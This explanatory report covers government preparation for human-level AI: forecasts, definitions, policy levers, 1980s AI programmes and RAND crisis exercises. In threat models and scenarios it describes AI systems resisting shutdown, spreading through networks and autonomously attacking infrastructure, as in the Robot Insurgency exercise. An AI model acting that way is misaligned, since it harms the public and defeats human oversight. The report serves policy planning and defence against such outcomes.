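# How governments prepare for human-level AI that may come soon: research, competitiveness and security

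## Human-level AI, its uncertain date and what governments can do

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at most cognitive work, such as reading, writing, calculating, planning and judging. Companies and officials often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best human experts in nearly every field. Laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build human-level systems, and governments have begun to prepare in case one succeeds soon. Some fund research into AI and the human mind. Others subsidise data centres, restrict the sale of advanced chips, test new systems for dangerous abilities or open talks with rival states.

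Each of these steps costs money, and nobody knows when human-level AI will come. A government that spends heavily to prepare for 2028 has wasted money if human-level AI doesn't come until 2050, and may have provoked a rival for nothing. Early arrival is when human-level AI comes before the date a government's plans assume. A government that planned for 2050 could then face human-level AI in 2028 with no way to test it and no agreement with anyone about its use.

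In US federal documents, "super intelligence" can refer to ordinary software. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order on the term, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told agencies to use the phrase for AI in general and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

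### Why definitions differ

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and proposes its own measure. People use the term to mean different things.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they measure. The first counts the tasks on which a system beats people. Another counts jobs, as in OpenAI's founding charter, which refers to most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates separately how well and how broadly a system performs. A psychometric family uses psychologists' tests for people. The researcher François Chollet measures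 how efficiently a system learns skills it was never prepared for. Aguilera Briones then tested against all five the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under the first family, which lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are old, but the definitions can disagree in the same way about any system whose abilities are uneven.

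The psychometric approach shows how uneven AI systems' abilities can be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten areas, each worth 10%. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. That score is now out of date, but the paper's distinction between human-level AI and "economy-level" AI remains useful. The test covers what one educated person can do, not the specialised know-how of a whole workforce, so a system could pass it and still lack the expertise a hospital or a shipyard needs. A firm may also replace workers with a machine that falls short of human level but is cheap and quick.

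The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which humans a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the share of that sample a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. A system might beat the median person in all ten, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten. Newspapers could describe either result as "human-level", but the second could come years after the first.

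Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the threshold for AGI decides when a company may announce success and when a rule or contract tied to AGI takes effect. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vague promises about a distant future attract investment and political attention because nobody can check them in the present. That is a fair warning to a finance ministry, though it applies less to near-term forecasts, since a prediction about 2028 can be checked soon.

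Lawmakers have mostly left human-level AI undefined. According to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), the US Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to plan for AGI without defining it, although an earlier draft had described systems that might equal or outdo people at most kinds of mental work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol where officials and specialists preferred to drop the single threshold and watch for particular abilities: automating research and development, working alone over long periods, and shaping military decisions. This approach is practical for governments because they can tie policies to abilities they can observe, without waiting for agreement on what AGI means.

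### What forecasters expected in 2026

In an interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" even odds of arriving by 2028. The Decoder explains in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that this means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects "full AGI" three to six years later, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Before accepting that a system is minimal AGI, Legg would require it to pass all the typical tasks, and teams of people with full access to its workings would then have to search for months without finding a weak point.

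*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

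Erdil and Kokotajlo also estimated the chance that a runaway acceleration in AI research will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They disagree about what happens once AI systems do the research themselves with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects the systems to find better methods, which produce better systems that find still better methods, and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil accepts that this loop could start but thinks there is too little evidence to expect it to run through many rounds before it stops. Even so, they agreed that governments need much the same thing whether the chance is one in five or one in two, namely a sensible plan.

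Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

The most distant dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of the panel from April and May. The survey set a demanding milestone, a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute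 asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave a date of 2047.

Readers often drop the "if". Multiplying through, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which pushes even odds into the later 2050s. (The figures are medians of separate answers, so the product is only approximate.)

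Legg and the panel can both be right, since a machine may do what most people typically do and still cost too much or fall short of the office work of the top tenth of surgeons or lawyers. But definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Hassabis sets a high bar and still expects AI to meet it by 2029, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same event.

Recent forecasting records give some support to the shorter dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, by a small margin. The institute's own survey provides a small example. It asked experts to predict the longest software task that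 AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Errors about software tasks over 18 months are weaker evidence about a milestone that covers every desk occupation and includes a price limit. They still suggest that a government should treat the panel's 20% by 2039 as a low estimate.

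### Research, competitiveness and security

Governments that prepare for human-level AI pursue three aims. The first is research into AI and cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, remember, learn and reason. AI research draws on cognitive science. Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both took their lists of abilities from the study of human cognition, and Congress required the Pentagon to examine cognitive science, among other subjects, for routes to AGI.

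Competitiveness is a country's ability to build, sell and use AI as well as its rivals do. Security is protection against attack, theft, misuse, war and loss of control. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

Jim Mitre of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises on public policy, gave the third aim more exact content before a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of human ones. Five problems follow:

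- **Wonder weapons.** The first state to have such a system might gain a sudden, decisive capability, for instance a cyberattack that disables the enemy's means of striking back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** Power might move more gradually, as armed forces adopt AI at scale and old balances change, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search.
- **Empowered non-experts.** A patient AI tutor could walk an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Knowing how is still short of doing it, but other technologies are making the doing easier too.
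- **Artificial entities.** A system able to write its own code and move through networks might act as an independent power and resist people who try to switch it off.
- **Instability.** States might misread one another's progress or intentions and strike, or arm, before anyone has built anything decisive.

These problems call for conflicting policies. Fear of a wonder weapon is a reason to hurry, but hurrying adds to the instability. How much weight each problem deserves depends on whether there is a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in power for the state that reaches human-level AI first. Officials disagree about whether there is one.

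The Pentagon has two conflicting aims for AI: to assess it carefully and to adopt it quickly. In the defence law of December 2025, Congress told the department to build a framework for assessing its AI systems, with tests, security requirements and ethical standards. But in its AI Acceleration Strategy, which Kraus quotes, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what its operators intend. The department also uses the strategy to create a "Barrier Removal Board" to clear away whatever slows adoption, which thorough tests could do. Kraus expects that the department may carry out the assessments less cautiously than the text of the law suggests.

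Protecting AI from theft serves both competitiveness and security. The same law directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because whoever has them can run it. Theft can therefore erase the maker's commercial lead and give an adversary the model's capabilities. Christiano also argues that if China could copy a superintelligence while it was still improving, American laboratories could not risk slowing down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Christiano would therefore have them pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. The pause would greatly reduce their competitiveness at first, but the added security would later help protect it.

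### The levers and how long they take

A policy lever is something a government can do to change how AI is developed, spread or used. Its lead time is the time from the decision to use it until it takes effect. Most of the levers below act on the people who build AI, the models, or compute. Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. The lead times are rough estimates for a country with working ministries and no declared emergency.

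| Lever | What a government does | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Pays for grants, institutes and shared equipment | Months to award money, 5 to 15 years to large results |
| Supply compute and energy | Builds or subsidises data centres and power, speeds up permits | 1 to 3 years for a data centre, up to 10 for power plants and grid lines |
| Attract talent | Eases visas, raises public pay, adds university places | Months for visas, 5 years or more for new doctorates |
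| Test models | Checks models for dangerous abilities | Weeks per model with an office in place, 1 to 2 years to build the office |
| License models | Forbids training or release without a permit | 1 to 3 years for the law and its rules |
| Restrict exports | Bars the sale of chips, tools or models to rivals | Weeks to issue a rule, a year or more before the rival feels it |
| Compel companies | Orders firms to supply, withhold or change a product | Days under existing powers, then possibly years in court |
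| Protect secrets | Guards weights and research against spies | Months for basic measures, years against a determined state |
| Cushion job losses | Extends benefits, retrains workers, changes taxes | Months through existing schemes, years for new ones |
| Negotiate | Sets up hotlines, shared rules or treaties | Months for a hotline, years for a treaty with inspections |

The American defence law gives the Pentagon until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Congress assigned planning for AGI to a committee under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) sets 1 April 2026 as the deadline for creating the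 committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress. The report is therefore due more than thirteen months after enactment, and any action on its findings would come later. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, just before 2028, the year by which Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance.

Some preparation needs no new law. In a video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre recommends that national security staff learn what current systems can do and have enough compute to try them on real problems. He also recommends that the government write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Participants in the Capitol meeting called such steps "no-regrets" actions, meaning that they are useful whenever human-level AI arrives.

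### When a measure pays

A simple calculation shows how much the date matters to a given choice. Let *p* be the chance that human-level AI arrives early, and *D* the net loss if it does so while the government is unprepared. A measure costs *C* and reduces that loss by *A*. It may also hasten human-level AI, raising *p* by *d*.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pD*. If it adopts the measure, it pays *C* for certain, the chance of early arrival becomes *p* + *d*, and the loss in that event shrinks to *D* − *A*. Its expected loss is then *C* + (*p* + *d*)(*D* − *A*). The measure pays when this total is smaller than *pD*, which simplifies to:

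*pA* > *C* + *d*(*D* − *A*)

The left side shows the protection the government can expect, and the right side shows the cost of the measure and the extra danger it creates.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, *D* is 100 and *p* is the chance of early arrival. A testing office costs 1, avoids 20 and does not hasten arrival, so it is worthwhile if 20*p* exceeds 1, which means *p* must be above 5%. A crash programme to build human-level AI first costs 10 and avoids 40, but raises the chance of early arrival by ten percentage points. It is worthwhile only if 40*p* exceeds 10 + 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 16, which means *p* must be above 40%. If the programme did not hasten arrival, the threshold would be 25%.

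If a government can afford only one of the two, the programme is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 75%, since the office's expected gain is 20*p* − 1 and the programme's is 40*p* − 16. That is far above the 40% at which the programme becomes better than doing nothing.

The formula leaves out lead times. A testing office that opens in two years prevents nothing if human-level AI comes in one. If *p* is 10% and half of that probability falls before the office opens, only the other 5% counts, and the office just breaks even.

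The formula also assumes that rivals do not react. If another state responded to the crash programme with one of its own and *d* doubled to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 40% to 55%. If the rival was already racing, *d* might be close to zero, because the programme would not have provoked it. Deciding which case is closer to the truth requires a judgement about a foreign government, which no forecast of the technology can provide.

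People also disagree about *D*, often by more than they disagree about dates. Suppose the office avoids a fixed 20% of the loss and the programme a fixed 40%. Someone who puts *D* at 10 would open the office only if the chance of early arrival were at least 50%, and would never back the programme. Someone who puts *D* at 1,000 would open the office at a 0.5% chance, but would back the programme only at 17.5% or more. No value of *D*, however large, brings the programme's threshold below 15%, because the harm from hastening arrival grows with *D*.

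## Japan's Fifth Generation programme and the American and British replies

Officials in Britain, Japan and the United States faced this kind of choice in the 1970s and 1980s, with much weaker computers and no better idea of when machines would match people. Britain cut its AI research after 1973. Japan announced a ten-year programme in 1981, and by 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community were all funding their own programmes.

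### Britain's cuts

The Science Research Council, which paid for much of British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to judge the state of AI. In his report, published in 1973, Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and human psychology, which would now count as cognitive science. He thought attempts to link the two by building general-purpose robots had achieved little. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. A robot with ten possible actions at each step has 100 two-step plans to compare, but ten billion ten-step plans.

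The council then withdrew support from most AI research, which survived at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. Lighthill's sceptical forecast held up well, since nobody built a general-purpose robot in that decade or the next. But some of Britain's specialists left for the United States, and when ministers wanted an AI programme ten years later, they had few people to staff it.

### What Japan set out to build

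Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had helped the country's companies catch up with foreign rivals in steel, cars and memory chips. In 1982 it began the Fifth Generation programme and founded a research institute in Tokyo with the main Japanese computer makers. MITI wanted to create a fifth generation of computers that could reason, following four generations built on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors.

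The programme's engineers chose a method called logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine searches for a proof. For example, the facts might be that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule might be that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Yumi's grandparent, the machine matches the rule against the facts until it finds Aiko. Each such step is a logical inference. MITI wanted parallel machines because a large problem has thousands of possible matches, and many processors can test them at the same time. A typical workstation of the time managed about 100,000 inferences a second, and MITI's target was between 100 million and 1 billion.

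People still disagree about MITI's motives. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who visited the institute in 1982, reported at the time that Japan wanted both to lead the computer industry and to answer the accusation that it lived off foreign ideas. Shapiro's account is easier to believe, because Nakamura and Shibuya were writing after the programme had failed commercially.

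MITI spent a little under 57 billion yen, or about $320 million. By the time the last of the work ended in March 1995, the institute had built five parallel machines, a programming language for them, and software for legal reasoning and proving theorems. Companies had little reason to buy any of it. To make the language run well on many processors, its designers had each process commit to the first rule that fitted and drop the others. They thereby gave up the search through alternatives, which had been much of the attraction of using logic. Ordinary processors also improved quickly, and workstations anyone could buy overtook the institute's specialised machines.

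A MITI-appointed committee credited the programme with major contributions to parallel software, though its members had an interest in justifying the ministry's spending. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* finds that the programme's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. Before the programme, European companies and universities had very little contact with each other, even within one country.

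### Alarm in Washington

Ray (1993) recalls that many Western observers believed MITI's joint research schemes had done much to build up Japan's computer and chip industries. They therefore took the new announcement seriously.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed account of the American response. DARPA commissioned the history and then stopped funding it, because the official in charge reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

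In the autumn of 1981 Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, asked Cooper for a large increase in research money. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. Japan happened to unveil its plans at the same time. Cooper and Kahn went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. They played up the threat anyway, as Cooper later admitted: "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

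Congress needed little persuading. In a 1983 book, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in a technology Americans had invented. In April 1983 a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan. The aide recommended substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

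Kahn's first written proposal assumed that Japan would spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. DARPA eventually spent about three times as much on its programme as MITI spent on the Fifth Generation. Britain's programme cost roughly $500 million at 1983 exchange rates, also more than Japan's. Both governments had responded to Japan's announcement, years before anyone could know how much it would spend.

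### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, on top of its existing computing budget. Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid, with shared equipment and networks at the base, then chips, parallel computers and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA planned to develop all the layers at once and then combine them into a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. The planners expected the machine to need ten billion instructions a second, a speed that an ordinary phone now exceeds.

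Kahn wanted to fund good research and see what came of it. Cooper doubted that Congress would give hundreds of millions of dollars for that and insisted on military products with deadlines. The final plan therefore included a product for each service, as *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology describes: robotic vehicles for the Army, software to help Navy commanders run a battle, and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots called the "pilot's associate".

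The vehicle shows how large a jump DARPA was promising. It had to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, planning its own route and dodging obstacles. The planners calculated that it would need an expert system (a program that applies specialists' if-then rules) with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

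Military products took a modest share of the budget: $130.5 million of the $689 million that Kahn proposed for the first phase in a draft of May 1983. Most of the rest would pay for technology that civilian companies could also use, and DARPA's managers cared little about the distinction between military and civilian technology. The plan had no separate heading for cognitive science. The closest item was funding for speech, vision and natural language, which also served human-computer interaction by letting people talk to machines in ordinary words.

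Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel warned in 1984 that AI was not as ready as DARPA thought. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared that DARPA's plan would waste a generation of young scientists on problems they could not yet solve. He instead recommended powerful small computers, which the market was already improving.

Brooks was largely right about the military products. DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle and the pilot's associate. Computer vision and general-purpose expert systems, the two technologies that had looked most promising, disappointed most. But the Navy got two expert systems that helped its staff plan and analyse operations, and the work on speech and natural language met or beat its targets. DARPA also helped make massively parallel computers practical, although programmers found them very hard to use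 for most tasks. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised the agency for neglecting software and favouring two manufacturers. One of them, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy the following year.

Roland and Shiman blame the overall failure on the fact that nobody managed to connect the layers. Managers came and went, they tried at least eight ways of running the programme, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted it further. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, many of the goals may have been premature. The vehicle supports this second explanation, since computer vision fell short before anyone could connect it to the rest. Roland and Shiman nearly agree at the end of their book, where they find it hard to see how the programme could have succeeded.

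### MCC and the antitrust laws

American companies also organised a reply. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company jointly owned by its members. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members. Joining cost $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and members then paid separately to take part in the research they wanted. MCC spent about $300 million over eight years.

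MCC's aims were commercial. It worked on computer-aided design, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. Members that paid for a piece of research had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. MCC also had a human-computer interaction laboratory and, from 1984, housed Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that people take for granted.

Antitrust law discouraged such ventures. In the United States a firm that proves its competitors conspired against it can collect three times its losses, and joint research by rivals can easily look like conspiracy. IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC, apparently because the Justice Department had only recently stopped pursuing them. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which limited damages against registered research ventures to actual losses. By 1991 companies had registered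 more than 173 ventures. The change cost taxpayers almost nothing and remained in place after the fear of Japan that prompted it had faded.

### Britain's Alvey programme

Japan had invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation. A British delegation visited Tokyo in October 1981 and came home convinced that Britain would do better with its own programme. The government then asked a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, to design one. Ministers responded to the committee in April 1983, telling Parliament that the industry was worried about "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983).

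Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, puts the cost of Britain's programme at £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. Keliher set out to explain why Margaret Thatcher's government agreed to this. Her government argued for keeping the state out of markets, favoured competition and opposed picking winners, yet it was paying rival firms to work together on a few technologies it had chosen.

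Those technologies were chip design, software engineering, "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which meant AI, and the "man-machine interface". The last of these gave human-computer interaction a more prominent place than it had in the American plan, with money for speech, displays and the study of how people use computers.

Alvey was mainly a civilian programme. The trade ministry, the defence ministry and the science research council funded it jointly (Hansard, 1988), and the defence ministry contributed only about £40 million. But most of the 50 or so firms taking part in 1984 had both civil and defence business (Hansard, 1984).

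Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, later judged it a partial success. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he credits it with better cooperation between companies and universities, a pool of highly skilled technologists and new techniques in industry. Few commercially successful products followed, which Oakley blames on the economy, above all on years of high interest rates that discouraged firms from investing in the researchers' inventions. As a former director, he has reason to look for causes outside the programme, but his argument is plausible because Alvey supported research and left companies to find money for factories and marketing. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

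### Did fear of Japan lead to bad bets?

Fear of Japan had a large effect on how much the Americans spent and how bold their promises were, but less on which technologies they chose. Kahn had picked out chips, computer design and AI before Cooper began using Japan as an argument, and DARPA never made Japanese-style logic machines the centre of its plan. MITI made the narrowest bet, committing a decade to one style of programming, and lost to the small, cheap computers whose importance Brooks had recognised.

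The fear did harm through the promises made to win funding. To get $1 billion from Congress, Cooper had to promise specific products by specific dates, so engineers began designing a vehicle around vision software that did not exist. When DARPA failed to keep the promises, it quietly dropped the programme's name and moved its computing money to other goals, and Congress never asked for an accounting. Fear also led to the antitrust reform, which was a good decision by most standards. A frightened legislature will apparently pass cheap, useful measures as readily as expensive ones, and its choice may depend on what officials and companies have ready to propose.

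### Did broad research funding pay anyway?

Some of the money produced lasting results. DARPA paid for MOSIS, a service that let university researchers send in chip designs over a network and receive working chips some weeks later. A generation of designers trained using MOSIS, which was valuable whether or not anyone achieved machine intelligence. The programme also produced DART, software for planning military transport. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim that DART's help in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything the programme had spent on AI, but give no calculation to support it.

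Most of the people who reported these benefits had a stake in them. Oakley was judging a programme he had run, and MITI chose the committee that praised the Fifth Generation. Even if the $1 billion bought something useful, the same money might have bought more elsewhere. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had backed networking research instead. DARPA had pioneered computer networks, but its managers kept them out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s, when the National Science Foundation had already taken the lead.

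Britain comes closest to a fair test, since it tried both cutting research funding and increasing it. The cuts after 1973 saved money but drove researchers away. Spending under the Alvey programme increased their number again, but did not rescue the British computer industry. Broad research funding seems to give a country people who can respond when a technology starts to work, and who would take years to replace. There is much less evidence that it makes the country's companies competitive.

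### Where the comparison with today fails

The greatest difference between the 1980s and today is the size of private investment. Computer companies in the 1980s did spend far more than governments, and IBM's research budget for 1982 was more than six times the cost of the whole Fifth Generation programme. But most of that money went into ordinary products, and companies showed little interest when Cooper toured the industry looking for partners in long-range AI research. A government could therefore change the direction of the field with a sum that was small by industry standards. The $1 billion for Strategic Computing was more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely on AI, and a public programme of the same size would hardly change their pace.

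The risks have changed too. In the 1980s the machines were so weak that a crash programme had almost no chance of bringing human-level AI closer, and failure cost only money. In the earlier formula, *d* was close to zero. Some computer scientists campaigned against Strategic Computing, but mostly because they worried about autonomous weapons and computers controlling nuclear missiles. These programmes therefore offer no evidence about how a government should weigh the danger of succeeding too soon.

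It was also easier then to find out what a rival was doing. MITI invited foreigners to its institute and published its results, and Cooper and Kahn could judge the Japanese effort by visiting. AI companies now keep the weights and training methods of many of their best models secret, so an official who made the same trip today would learn much less.

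## RAND's exercises: how officials choose when human-level AI is announced

If a rival launches a crash programme today, officials will have to judge it from intelligence reports and companies' claims, perhaps within days. RAND has been helping them practise through its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play a meeting of the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a sudden development in AI. Rich Girven, who works on the project, wrote in October 2025 that RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. The number of simulations has since grown to hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

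### How an exercise runs

Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which brings together the cabinet secretaries and agency heads responsible for security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each participant takes a post and speaks for its interests, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. They work out what the crisis means for the United States, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the president. The expert then briefs them on new developments, usually bad ones, and they choose again. Some groups finish by asking what the government could have done beforehand.

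Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs, looking for the questions that participants' recommendations depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans that should already have existed.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

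Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. They often proposed investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Data might help within months, but relaxing energy regulations is a poor response to a twelve-month programme because data centres and power plants take so long to build.

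Participants' recommendations depended on three judgements, including whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who believed it would were more willing to speed up American development even if that made relations with China less stable. They also favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow because agencies review one another's proposals, lawyers check them and Congress has to approve the money. But officials might also discover during these steps that the company's claim was false, so the participants most certain of the danger would have skipped the checks most likely to show they were wrong.

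Participants also disagreed about whether China or the technology was the greater threat. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Others worried more about the safety of AI systems and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Finally, participants had to judge how much time the government had, and their answers depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who pictures software that can do the work of a capable office worker can expect years of gradual adoption, while someone who pictures a system that quickly improves itself may expect only weeks. Disagreements over the definition therefore led to disagreements over whether to act immediately.

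### Robot Insurgency

The second published report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes an exercise about losing control of AI. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants consider military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems. A week later they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

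In all four runs, participants most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses were incompatible: mobilising against China would make it hard to ask for its help a week later. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

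Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to disconnect them or what the economic damage would be. They wanted a plan written in advance, backup systems, and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Most people with the skills for such a team work for AI companies, so several participants thought the government would need to partner with those companies.

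### Exercises on other crises

RAND has since published results from other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Early warning of outbreaks emerged as the most urgent need. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption.

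European governments have tried the same format. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer. To act against the developer, ministers had to admit their own failure and damage a strategic asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which left the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer of little use.

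The officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. American participants had asked for independent expertise too, in a different scenario and under a different political system, so the need for it is one of the better-supported findings. The evidence would be stronger if the exercises hadn't all used RAND's method.

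Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately worked through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

### How far to trust a rehearsal

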